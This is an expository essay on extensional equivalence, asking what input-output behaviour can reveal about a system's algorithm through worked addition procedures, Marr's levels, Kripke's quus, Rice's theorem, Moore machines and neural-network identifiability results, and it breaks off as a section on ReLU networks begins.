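# Extensional equivalence: what input-output behaviour can and cannot reveal about a system's algorithm

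## Functions, procedures and extensional equivalence

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent when they return the same output for every input in a stated set, even if they use quite different steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of two rules, one that adds 1 to a number and another that adds 2 and then subtracts 1. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which rule is being used. The idea comes from logic and computer science, but the practical problem arises wherever people can observe what a system does and not easily how it does it. Psychologists face it when they study mental arithmetic, as do researchers studying how a neural network adds.

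### Two senses of "function"

In set theory, a function is a set of ordered pairs. Each pair joins an input to its output, and no input appears with two different outputs. Two functions that contain the same pairs are the same function, regardless of how the outputs are worked out. "Function" is also commonly used to mean a rule for getting from input to output, and in that sense "add 1" and "add 2, subtract 1" look like two different functions.

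The logician Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus, a notation for functions as rules, and had to decide when two of them count as the same. Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, spoke of functions "in extension" when the test is that both accept the same inputs and give the same value for each. He spoke of functions "in intension" when a difference in the meaning of the rule is enough to make them different. He thought the second notion vague. Different systems of notation can make it exact in different ways, so there are many notions of function in intension, some stricter than others. (Philosophers of language use "intension" for something else, sameness of value in every possible situation, and by that standard the two rules for adding 1 match in intension as well.)

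Here, "function" means the set of input-output pairs, and "procedure" means a rule that a person or machine can follow step by step. The domain is the set of inputs on which we compare two procedures. A procedure's extension is its complete set of input-output pairs over that domain. Procedures P and Q are extensionally equivalent on a domain D when P(x) = Q(x) for every x in D. Agreement on fifty test questions is evidence of equivalence on a larger domain, sometimes good evidence, but does not establish it.

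### Marr's three levels

Researchers who study minds and machines usually frame this question as the vision neuroscientist David Marr did. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) used the example of a supermarket cash register, which he described at three levels.

The first, which Marr called the computational level, describes what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, two piles cost the same whether paid for separately or together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that these conditions are enough to define addition.

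The second level describes how a system computes its output. It has two parts, a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the opposite. Several algorithms may also be available for the same task and representation. An algorithm is the operations a system performs on particular representations to get from input to output.

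The third level is the physical device. A child adding on paper from right to left may use the same algorithm as the cash register, though the two are physically very different. Marr also mentioned a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Two extensionally equivalent systems compute the same function, which is the "what" in Marr's first level. They can still differ at the second and third levels, algorithm and implementation, and Marr held that the three levels are only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each.

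### Four ways to add

Addition of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has few enough cases to list in full. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of inputs, with sums from 0 to 198. The following four procedures, each applied to 57 + 68, give the correct sum for every pair.

Column addition is the method taught in school. In the units column, 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1 to the tens column. There, 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the result is 125.

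Counting on starts at the first number and adds 1 for each unit in the second. To compute 57 + 68, it goes from 57 to 58, 59, 60 and so on, reaching 125 after 68 steps.

The stored table has a row for each possible first number and a column for each possible second number, so it holds 10,000 sums. Row 57, column 68 contains 125. Answering a question involves no adding, because whoever filled in the table had already done it.

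Addition by remainders is less familiar. Adding modulo 8 means adding and keeping only the remainder after division by 8. The procedure first replaces each number with two remainders, one for division by 8 and one for division by 25. For 57 these are 1 and 7; for 68 they are 4 and 18. It then adds the two kinds separately. Modulo 8, 1 + 4 = 5. Modulo 25, 7 + 18 = 25, which leaves 0. The sum therefore leaves remainder 5 on division by 8 and remainder 0 on division by 25. Of the multiples of 25 below 200 (0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 and 175), only 125 leaves remainder 5 on division by 8, so the sum is 125.

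That there is always exactly one such number follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, and the reason is short. Suppose two numbers from 0 to 199 had the same pair of remainders. Their difference would be a multiple of both 8 and 25. Since 8 and 25 have no common factor above 1, it would be a multiple of 8 × 25 = 200, and the only multiple of 200 that small is 0. So the two numbers are the same. The largest sum in the domain is 99 + 99 = 198, which is below 200, so the remainders always pin down the answer. A formula does the recovery in general: multiply the first remainder by 25 and the second by 176, add, and keep the remainder after division by 200. Here that gives 25 × 5 + 176 × 0 = 125. (The formula contains an addition of its own. A purist could replace it with a list of 200 entries, one for each pair of remainders.)

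Marr's point about representation applies to this last method. The pair (5, 0) makes it obvious that the sum is a multiple of 25 but gives almost no idea of how large the sum is.

### What it would mean to identify the algorithm

All four adders have the same extension on this domain. Identifying an unknown adder's algorithm would mean finding out which of these procedures, or which other one, it actually follows. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller makes this precise with two grades of equivalence. Procedures are weakly equivalent, or extensionally equivalent, if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, their intermediate states match one for one and matching states lead to matching states. Counting on from 57 to 125 passes through 67 intermediate numbers, while column addition passes through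 a units digit and a carry. These states can't be matched one for one, so the two procedures are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits these outputs, and so does the same rule with the final n replaced by 2n − n. Owen Flanagan had proposed accepting both as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour, since they always give the same output. Buller objects that a machine following the second rule goes through states that a machine following the first does not, so as hypotheses about how a given machine works, at most one can be true. This seems right for anyone asking how the machine works, though accepting both rules makes more sense for someone who only needs to predict the next output.

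Strong equivalence is one of several possible standards for calling two algorithms the same. For example, counting on from the larger number, which would take 57 steps instead of 68 to add 57 and 68, could be a new algorithm or a version of the old one. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially" the same, but *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) shows that how finely to draw the classes is in dispute. The four adders differ enough that most reasonable standards will distinguish them.

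### How a neural network produces an answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically using example data. Suppose a large language model receives the text "57 + 68 =". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines the results and passes new numbers to the next layer. Some layers also mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. The numbers the layers produce, called activations, change with every input,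 while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer gives a score, called a logit, to every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the program either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the choice is "125", the model has added correctly. Small networks trained only on arithmetic work in much the same way, often with a single token for each number.

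This describes the algorithm in one sense, since anyone with the weights can reproduce every multiplication, but it doesn't show which procedure those multiplications amount to. They could be looking up an answer in a stored table, adding columns or working with remainders. Keller and Eisenmann observe that researchers understand the hardware of language models well and can write down the matrix multiplications exactly, yet find it hard to say what procedure underlies a network's decisions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's levels to neural networks, distinguish two kinds of claim. "The network adds the units first and then passes a carry to the tens" would be a claim about the algorithm, and "These neurons encode the carry" would be a claim about its implementation.

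Good performance doesn't show which procedure a system uses either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on what language models can teach linguistics, records several commentators' concern that a model that matches human behaviour at Marr's computational level need not process sentences as people do. Similarly, a system that produces correct sums need not add the way people do.

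### Equivalent on what domain, and in what record?

The four adders are equivalent on the numbers from 0 to 99, but not when 100 is also allowed as an input. For 100 + 100, column addition and counting on both give 200. The remainder method finds remainders 0 and 0 and returns 0. The table has no row for 100 and returns nothing.

A smaller domain has the opposite effect and can make a procedure that is wrong elsewhere equivalent to correct ones. For example, column addition that never carries from the units to the tens gives 115 for 57 + 68. But in 5,500 of the 10,000 pairs, the units digits sum to 9 or less, so there is nothing to carry and the procedure is correct. On a domain of only those pairs, it is extensionally equivalent to the other four procedures. Church's account of functions also depends on the domain. He distinguished a function that returns any input unchanged from one that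 accepts only functions and returns them unchanged. He counted them as different because they accept different inputs, even though they agree wherever both apply.

The choice of what to record as output matters just as much. If an experimenter records only the last digit of each answer, the careless adder becomes equivalent to the rest on all 10,000 pairs, since a missing carry never changes the units digit. Similarly, two networks may both choose "125" but give different scores to "115" or "124", so they are equivalent if the record contains only the chosen token, but not if it contains the logits. Before counting agreements, the experimenter must also decide whether "125" and "The answer is 125" are the same output.

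A claim of equivalence is therefore incomplete until it names a domain and a way of recording outputs. Once it does, any evidence beyond the correct outputs on that domain that could still tell the procedures apart is residual evidence. Marr relied on evidence of this sort in his own field. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both built on the same theory of what the task was, and it was mainly experiments on human perception that convinced them the brain does not use the first. For an adder, the main kinds are:

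- answers to unusual inputs, such as 100 + 100;
- finer-grained outputs, such as the logits of answers the network did not choose;
- errors, meaning which sums go wrong and what the wrong answers are;
- running time and memory, where 68 steps of counting contrast with one lookup;
- the course of learning and forgetting, and the effects of damage;
- intermediate states inside the system, such as a carry or a pair of remainders.

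## The argument that outputs alone cannot identify an algorithm

Suppose an investigator has none of this residual evidence. She has put all 10,000 questions from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 to an unknown adder and received the correct sum every time. She wants to know whether it adds in columns or works with remainders. The argument that these answers can't tell her has three premises:

1. Her evidence consists only of input-output pairs.
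2. Column addition and addition by remainders are extensionally equivalent on this domain.
3. Evidence favours a hypothesis over a rival only if the hypothesis makes that evidence more probable than the rival does.

Each answer is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so no list of answers, however long, favours either. Linguists have the same difficulty choosing between two grammars that generate exactly the same sentences.

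### The Bayesian form

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, allows a more exact statement. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)) × (P(H₁) / P(H₂))

Here P(H₁ | E) means the probability of H₁ given E. The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the hypotheses after the evidence. The right side contains the prior odds P(H₁) / P(H₂), which compare them before the evidence, and the likelihood ratio P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

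Suppose the investigator starts with probability 0.60 for column addition, 0.30 for remainders and 0.10 for the careless adder that never carries. She asks for 57 + 68 and gets 125, which the careless adder would not have returned, so its probability drops to 0. The other two rise in proportion, to 0.67 and 0.33. The odds between them are still 2 to 1, and the remaining 9,999 answers won't change that. Her test confirmed column addition in the sense of raising its probability, but it confirmed the remainder method by the same factor.

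### How well the premises hold up

Most investigators have more evidence than premise 1 supposes. A psychologist can time the answers (though someone could tune one procedure to reproduce another's timings), and an engineer can open the device. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what outputs alone can show. Background knowledge also goes beyond the outputs, though less obviously. An investigator who knows that the device can store only 1,000 numbers can rule out a table of 10,000 sums before she asks the first question.

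Premise 2 needs proof. Arithmetic provides it for fully defined adders, but for a brain or a neural network, researchers usually observe agreement on a sample of inputs and extrapolate from it. The premise can also fail because a hypothesis about a real system includes more than a procedure, such as how often the system makes errors. If a device that counts makes more errors than a device that looks sums up, a long run of correct answers is more probable from the device that looks them up.

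Vague hypotheses cause a similar problem. "The adder uses a stored table" gives no predictions unless we know what the table contains. Suppose a clerk filled it in, with a 99.9% chance of getting each entry right. The probability that all 10,000 entries are right is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, whereas column addition without slips is certain to give 10,000 correct answers. Correct answers therefore favour column addition over the clerk's table by about 22,000 to 1, but they don't favour it over a table of correct sums. So outputs can count against tables in general if tables tend to contain mistakes, but the investigator's belief that clerks make such mistakes doesn't come from the outputs.

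Premise 3 is half of the law of likelihood, the statistical principle that data support one hypothesis over another if and only if the data are more probable under the first. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) attributes the law to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who later doubted that a given likelihood ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. The argument about algorithms doesn't need ratios to measure strength consistently, because it uses only the case where the ratio is exactly 1.

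*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) raises the different problem of maximally likely alternatives, hypotheses tailored to make the observed data certain. A stored table is an example, since for any record of answers, right or wrong, some table contains exactly those answers. This is a reason to doubt that a high likelihood is enough to make a hypothesis credible, but it doesn't suggest that equal likelihoods could favour one hypothesis over another. Error statisticians, who reject the law, ask instead whether a hypothesis has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Column addition has no advantage by that standard either, because an adder working with remainders would have passed the same test.

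### Can simplicity decide?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. The investigator might do the same, but she first needs a measure of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of entities it postulates. Among the adders, counting on has the shortest instructions but takes the most steps. The table takes one step but stores 10,000 sums. Column addition is simple for a machine that stores decimal digits, and the remainder method is simple for one that already stores numbers as remainders. It's hard to rank the adders by simplicity without knowing something about the machine.

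Suppose the investigator settles on a measure of simplicity anyway. In the Bayesian approach, she uses it to set her prior odds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 to give simpler equations higher prior probabilities, and that Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. If she sides with Wrinch and Jeffreys and starts at 9 to 1 for column addition, she will also finish at 9 to 1, because no answer to her questions can change the odds. Likelihoodists would reject her use of prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains that they think statisticians should compare hypotheses only by objective likelihood ratios.

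Another defence of simplicity comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed in 1973 that a model with many adjustable parameters tends to predict new data worse than its fit to old data suggests. This is a good reason to distrust a table with 10,000 adjustable entries when we have seen only 500 answers. It does not apply to fully specified, equivalent procedures, because they make identical predictions on the domain.

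John Stuart Mill's more modest version of the principle is that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B together when A suffices. The Open Encyclopedia calls this a "razor of silence", because anyone following it says nothing about B. It contrasts this with a "razor of denial", under which one would prefer "A and not B". If "this system computes sums" is enough to predict the outputs, Mill's rule is a reason to say nothing about carries, but not to claim that the system adds without them.

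Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, allows that simplicity may have no global justification but can still be justified in particular cases. An investigator who knows that the adder's builder had little memory to work with, or that a training process favours certain kinds of solution, has a factual reason for unequal prior odds. That reason is evidence about the adder's origin, and she should be able to say where she got it. Without such evidence, the simplest procedure is a convenient description, which is often all she needs for prediction.

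### Too few observations: Kripke's "quus"

People often confuse this argument with two other problems. One is working out from finitely many observations which function a system computes. The other is deciding whether two given programs compute the same function.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of the difficulty with finite observations in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

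x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* describes a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and who now answers "125" to 68 + 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done before fits quus as well as it fits plus, and if the person meant quus in those sums, the answer to 68 + 57 should have been 5.

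Kripke's sceptic asks which fact makes it true that a person meant plus, not only how anyone could know it. The question remains even if the person has a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour. The person's dispositions don't settle it, because quus can be redefined to differ from addition only at numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. Kripke also rejects appeals to simplicity and to the idea that the person embodies an adding machine. The investigator's more ordinary difficulty is that many functions fit a finite record, which is true even if the sceptic is wrong about meaning.

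On the domain from 0 to 99, for example, 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs have both numbers below 57, which leaves 6,751 pairs untested. Even if every answer must be a whole number from 0 to 198, 199 to the power 6,751 functions agree with addition on the pairs already tried. Further questions can separate these functions. The question 68 + 57 separates plus from quus, and asking about all 6,751 remaining pairs rules out every function except addition. No question can separate the four adders, because they give the same answer for every pair. On an unlimited domain, no finite number of questions could identify even the function.

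Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. The models they tested on addition were almost perfect up to the number lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, sometimes by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite test doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases. They also discuss Kripke's own answer to the sceptic, that a community's practice of correcting its members settles which continuation is right, and point out that this doesn't settle what capacity produces the answers. That question would remain even for a model that added correctly at every length.

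### One function, infinitely many programs

Even the complete function, with every value on an infinite domain, doesn't determine a program. If one program computes a function, infinitely many do, as the standard padding proof shows.

Let P be a program that computes the function f, and let z be a variable that P doesn't use. For each whole number k, let Pₖ consist of k copies of the instructions "add 1 to z, subtract 1 from z", followed by P. The extra instructions always finish and change nothing that P uses, so Pₖ returns whatever P returns and runs forever on exactly the inputs where P does. The programs Pₖ therefore all compute f, but no two are the same because their lengths differ. Similarly, adding units whose outgoing weights are all zero changes a neural network without changing its outputs.

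Padding may not produce different algorithms. It's natural to say that P₁₀₀₀ idles and then uses the same algorithm as P, and by Yanofsky's definition the whole series could count as one algorithm. A variation on the proof partly answers this objection. Let Qₖ return a stored answer for each of the first k inputs and run P on all the others. (If f has no value at a stored input, Qₖ runs forever there.) Every Qₖ computes f, but Q₁₀₀₀ does none of P's work on the first thousand inputs. Whether Q₁₀₀₀ and Q₁₀₀₁ are different algorithms is debatable. For addition, the four adders are better evidence than padding that one function can have several quite different algorithms.

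### Comparing two programs: Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which often comes up here, concerns the opposite problem, where the investigator has the full text of a program and wants to know about the function it computes.

Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each computes a function, which has no value at inputs where the machine never halts. A property of machines is extensional if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some machines have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial extensional property is undecidable, meaning that no single program can take any machine's number and always halt with the right answer on whether that machine has the property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this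 for programs that list the members of a set. He noted that special methods will still exist for particular functions.

"Computes addition" is a property of this kind, and no program can decide in general whether another program has it. If a checker could, it would also decide whether any machine M halts on any input w. Given M and w, we can write a program A that first runs M on w and, if that finishes, returns the sum of its own two inputs. A computes addition if M halts on w and otherwise never returns anything, so running the checker on A would settle whether M halts on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this for every M and w. A general test of whether two programs are equivalent is impossible for the same reason, since one could apply it to A and an ordinary adding program.

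None of this affects the four adders, because they always halt and there are only 10,000 input pairs. Running two of them on every pair shows whether they are equivalent, but the outputs still don't identify the program that produced them. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover whether a program uses carries or how long it runs, because two programs for the same function can differ in both respects. Some questions about a program's text are easy to answer, such as whether it has more than 50 instructions.

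In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) proved a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which process sequences and reuse the results of earlier steps. Their idealised network adds vectors (lists of numbers), multiplies them by matrices, replaces negative entries with 0, and has control instructions for jumping and halting. They show how to translate these machines into Turing machines and back, so every nontrivial extensional property of the machines is undecidable. One example is robustness, which means roughly that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Unlike any network on actual hardware, the machines have unlimited memory, use exact fractions and may run forever. Dantsin and Wolpert note that the result doesn't rule out methods for restricted classes of networks.

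### When behaviour does fix a machine

Under stronger assumptions, behaviour can reveal a good deal about a system's internal workings. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied what a tester can learn about a sealed machine by feeding in inputs and watching the outputs. His machines have finitely many internal states, and the current state and input together determine the next state. He showed, however, that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. For example, after a million inputs, the tester can't exclude a machine that counts to a million and then changes its behaviour.

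However, a finite experiment can identify a machine, apart from the names of its states, if the machine can get from any state to any other and no two of its states are interchangeable. This assumes that the tester knows the possible inputs and outputs and the number of states. Moore also proved that among machines with a given behaviour in which every state can lead to every other, exactly one is smallest, again apart from the names of its states.

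A machine can add two binary numbers by receiving one digit of each at a time, from the right, and writing one digit of the sum at each step. Each output depends on the state and the current input, which is a common variant of Moore's definition. If the tester enters 1 and 1, the machine writes 0. If the tester then enters 0 and 0, it writes 1. If the first input had been 0 and 0 instead, the same second input would have produced 0. The two first inputs must therefore leave the machine in different states. Two states are enough, one for "carry" and one for "no carry".

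Here outputs alone show that the machine keeps track of the carry, but not in what form. One device might have two interchangeable carry states and alternate between them. Another, built for numbers up to some fixed length, might store all the digits so far, recompute the whole sum at every step by counting on, and write only the newest digit. The smallest machine that produces these outputs is the same for both. To conclude that a real device is that machine, the tester must assume it has no redundant states, and there is little reason to assume this of a brain or a trained network.

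The result also depends on entering the digits one pair at a time. If the tester enters "57 + 68" as a single input and receives "125" as a single output, earlier questions have no effect on later answers, so the smallest machine has one state. This machine is in effect the stored table, but it is the same for all four adders, so it does not show that a given adder looks its answers up.

### What a program adds to the function's values

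An investigator who could read the program as well as run it would see the algorithm. Hoyrup and Rojas (2016), in *On the Information Carried by Programs About the Objects they Compute*, asked only how much more a program reveals about the function it computes than an endless list of the function's values does. Earlier theorems had shown that it reveals nothing more if the function has a value at every input and a method can always decide whether a function has the property in question. A program can reveal more when a method can only confirm the property, meaning that it halts if the function has the property and runs forever otherwise.

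Their main theorem identifies this difference as an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A method can confirm a property from programs if and only if a method can confirm it from the function's values together with any such bound. The length of any program that computes the function is one such bound. The theorem holds for computable objects in effective topological spaces, a broad class that includes spaces of infinite sequences and of functions. A similar equivalence holds for computing one such object from another.

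An example that goes back to Richard Friedberg in 1958 shows how a bound on program length can help. Suppose an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s has a certain property if it is all zeros, or if it starts with n zeros followed by a 1, where n has complexity below log₂(n) − 1. Nobody can confirm that the all-zero sequence has this property just by reading digits, because a 1 might still appear after n zeros for some n that is too complex. Suppose the reader also knows that some program of at most k bits generates the sequence. If a 1 does appear, that program can compute n with a fixed number c of extra bits, so n has complexity at most k + c. Once the reader has seen 2^(k + c + 2) zeros, any possible n is large enough that k + c is below log₂(n) − 1. The reader can then stop, because the sequence has the property whether or not a 1 ever appears.

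The theorem concerns only what a program reveals about the function it computes. A program also contains facts about the algorithm. For example, a program for column addition has a variable for the carry, and a program for addition by remainders needn't have one. If the investigator already has every value on the domain from 0 to 99, reading the program would tell her nothing new about the function but would answer her question about the algorithm. There are exceptions even for facts about functions. Hoyrup and Rojas show that for some tasks whose outputs lie outside effective topological spaces, a program provides strictly more information than the function's values and a bound on the program's size.

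They also show that no general method can take the function's values and a bound on program length, produce a program for the function and stop. For sequences of 0s and 1s, one method eventually succeeds but doesn't signal when it has. It lists all programs up to the length bound and crosses off each one that returns a wrong digit. At every stage it proposes a composite program, which runs all the remaining candidates side by side and returns the first answer that any of them gives. After finitely many revisions, the proposal computes the right sequence and never changes again. Its match with the system's outputs is no reason to think that the system itself runs many programs in parallel.

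## Evidence from unusual inputs and finer-grained outputs

The argument that outputs cannot identify an algorithm applies to a given set of inputs and a given way of recording outputs, and an investigator can change either.

### Asking about larger numbers

Suppose she has received all 10,000 correct answers and now asks for 150 + 75. As with 100 + 100, column addition and counting on give the correct sum, 225, and the stored table returns nothing. The remainder method returns 25, the only number from 0 to 199 that leaves the same remainders as 225 when divided by 8 and 25.

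This wrong answer is useful because it fits a pattern. Numbers that differ by 200 have the same pair of remainders, so the remainder method's answer is 200 too low whenever the true sum is between 200 and 399. If the adder also returns 40 for 120 + 120, the investigator has good reason to suspect that it uses remainders. She doesn't have proof, because a column adder that subtracts 200 from any total of 200 or more would be extensionally equivalent to the remainder method for inputs from 0 to 199. She prefers the remainder explanation because few people would build such a column adder.

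She would learn less from a correct answer of 225. It would rule out the remainder method with 8 and 25, but a version that also kept the remainder after division by 27 would be right for every sum below 8 × 25 × 27 = 5,400. A larger table would also contain the answer.

Column addition and counting on give the same answer for all whole numbers, so telling them apart by their answers requires other kinds of input. For 2.5 + 1.5, column addition gives 4.0 if the user lines up the decimal points. Counting on by ones reaches 3.5 with half a unit left over, and the next step depends on details missing from the original description. This difficulty is common with unusual inputs, because a hypothesis about how a system handles ordinary inputs may not cover them.

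### Recording a score for every answer

The investigator can also keep the same questions and record more about each answer. Suppose two programs score every candidate from 0 to 198 and return the one with the highest score. The closeness rule gives each candidate minus its distance from the true sum. The remainder rule gives one point for having the same remainder as the true sum on division by 8, and another for having the same remainder on division by 25. For 57 + 68, some of the scores are:

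| Candidate | Closeness rule | Remainder rule |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0 | 2 |
| 124 | −1 | 0 |
| 117 | −8 | 1 |
| 100 | −25 | 1 |

Only the true sum matches both remainders, so the two rules choose the same answer for all 10,000 pairs. The scores of the losing candidates distinguish the rules after one question. The closeness rule ranks 124 and 126 joint second, while the remainder rule gives both a score of 0 and ranks 31 other numbers joint second.

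These scores are outputs too, and different procedures can produce the same ones. A program could find 125 by column addition and then score the candidates by their remainders. That would be odd, so the scores are still some evidence that the program works with remainders. (Score patterns are also part of the evidence about networks trained on modular addition, which a later section covers.) Logits are a finer record than probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit changes all the scores but not the probabilities that a language model computes from them.

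### Did the procedures compute different functions all along?

One could object that this evidence doesn't address the original problem. Two procedures that give different answers to 150 + 75 compute different functions on the larger domain, and nobody doubted that outputs can distinguish different functions. The same applies to two scoring rules once their scores count as outputs.

The objection is right, but the new evidence can still help with the original question. The investigator wanted to know how the device adds 57 and 68. If it uses the same procedure for 150 and 75, an answer of 25 is evidence about both sums. But she has to assume that it does, and she could be wrong. A device might look up sums of numbers below 100 in a table and use remainders for everything else, just as a person who knows 3 + 4 by heart may have to work out 57 + 68.

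Each wider domain or finer record eliminates some procedures, but those that remain agree on everything recorded so far, so the record can't distinguish them. Perhaps a rich enough domain would leave only one. Neural networks with real-number inputs are a good test of this idea, because mathematicians have worked out what an investigator could infer from the exact output for every real input.

### Tanh networks: outputs that fix the weights

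In a simple feedforward network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. One traditional choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With one input, one output and a single layer of h hidden neurons between them, the network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

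Reordering the neurons changes the weights without changing f. So does reversing the signs of a, b and c for one neuron, since −a tanh(−bx − c) = a tanh(bx + c). Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that only these changes and their combinations preserve f if the network is irreducible. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the four ways a network can be reducible: a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, a neuron has an incoming weight of zero, two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias with the signs reversed. Sussmann also showed that a network is irreducible exactly when no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. An irreducible network with three hidden neurons has 6 possible orders and 8 combinations of signs, so exactly 48 settings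 of its weights give the same f.

The weights of a reducible network can vary in more ways without changing the function it computes. If two neurons both compute tanh(x), only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 4. Almost all weight settings are irreducible, but Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not sample weights at random and may favour redundant solutions. The same paper gives an algorithm that merges redundant neurons, standardises the signs and sorts what remains. Two networks of this kind compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both. Rice's theorem rules out such a test for programs in general, but not for a class this narrow.

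Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with any number of layers. Under his conditions, the function fixes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and every weight and bias, again apart from order and signs. The conditions are that:

- every weight is nonzero;
- the biases within a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value;
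- the ratio of two weights from the same neuron into the next layer is not a fraction with a small denominator (at most 100 times the square of the number of neurons in that next layer).

The proof treats the input as a complex number. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, explain the idea using tanh(z/2), which becomes infinite when z is an odd multiple of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ therefore becomes infinite at the inputs

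t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ) / w, for every whole number m.

These points, called poles, are evenly spaced on a vertical line in the complex plane. For w = 2 and θ = 3, the line is at −1.5 and the poles are π apart. The spacing gives the size of w, and the position of the line then gives θ, except that both signs could be flipped, because w = −2 and θ = −3 produce the same poles. In the second layer, infinitely many new poles cluster around each first-layer pole. The third layer adds poles that cluster around those, and so on, so the number of levels of clustering gives the depth of the network. The rest of the proof recovers the weights one layer at a time.

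Even if a device accepts only real inputs, its outputs can in principle reveal the functions' values at complex ones. The functions are analytic, so their exact values on any interval of real inputs, however short, determine their values everywhere else.

Vlačić and Bölcskei observed in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019) that Fefferman's conditions exclude only a negligible fraction of possible weight settings, but that this fraction includes many networks people use, since a single missing connection or zero bias violates the conditions. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020), they removed these conditions for tanh and described all the networks that compute a given function, requiring only that every neuron contribute to the output.

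These results show much more than outputs could show about the adders. Two irreducible one-layer tanh networks with the same function can differ only in the order of their neurons and in reversed signs. Their intermediate states still match one for one, so the networks are strongly equivalent in Buller's sense. However, the investigator has to know in advance that the system is a tanh network, because many other devices could compute the same f. Moore's tester similarly had to know the number of states in the machine.

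### ReLU networks: one function, different depths

Most of the recent work concerns another activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ρ(x) = max(0, x). It returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

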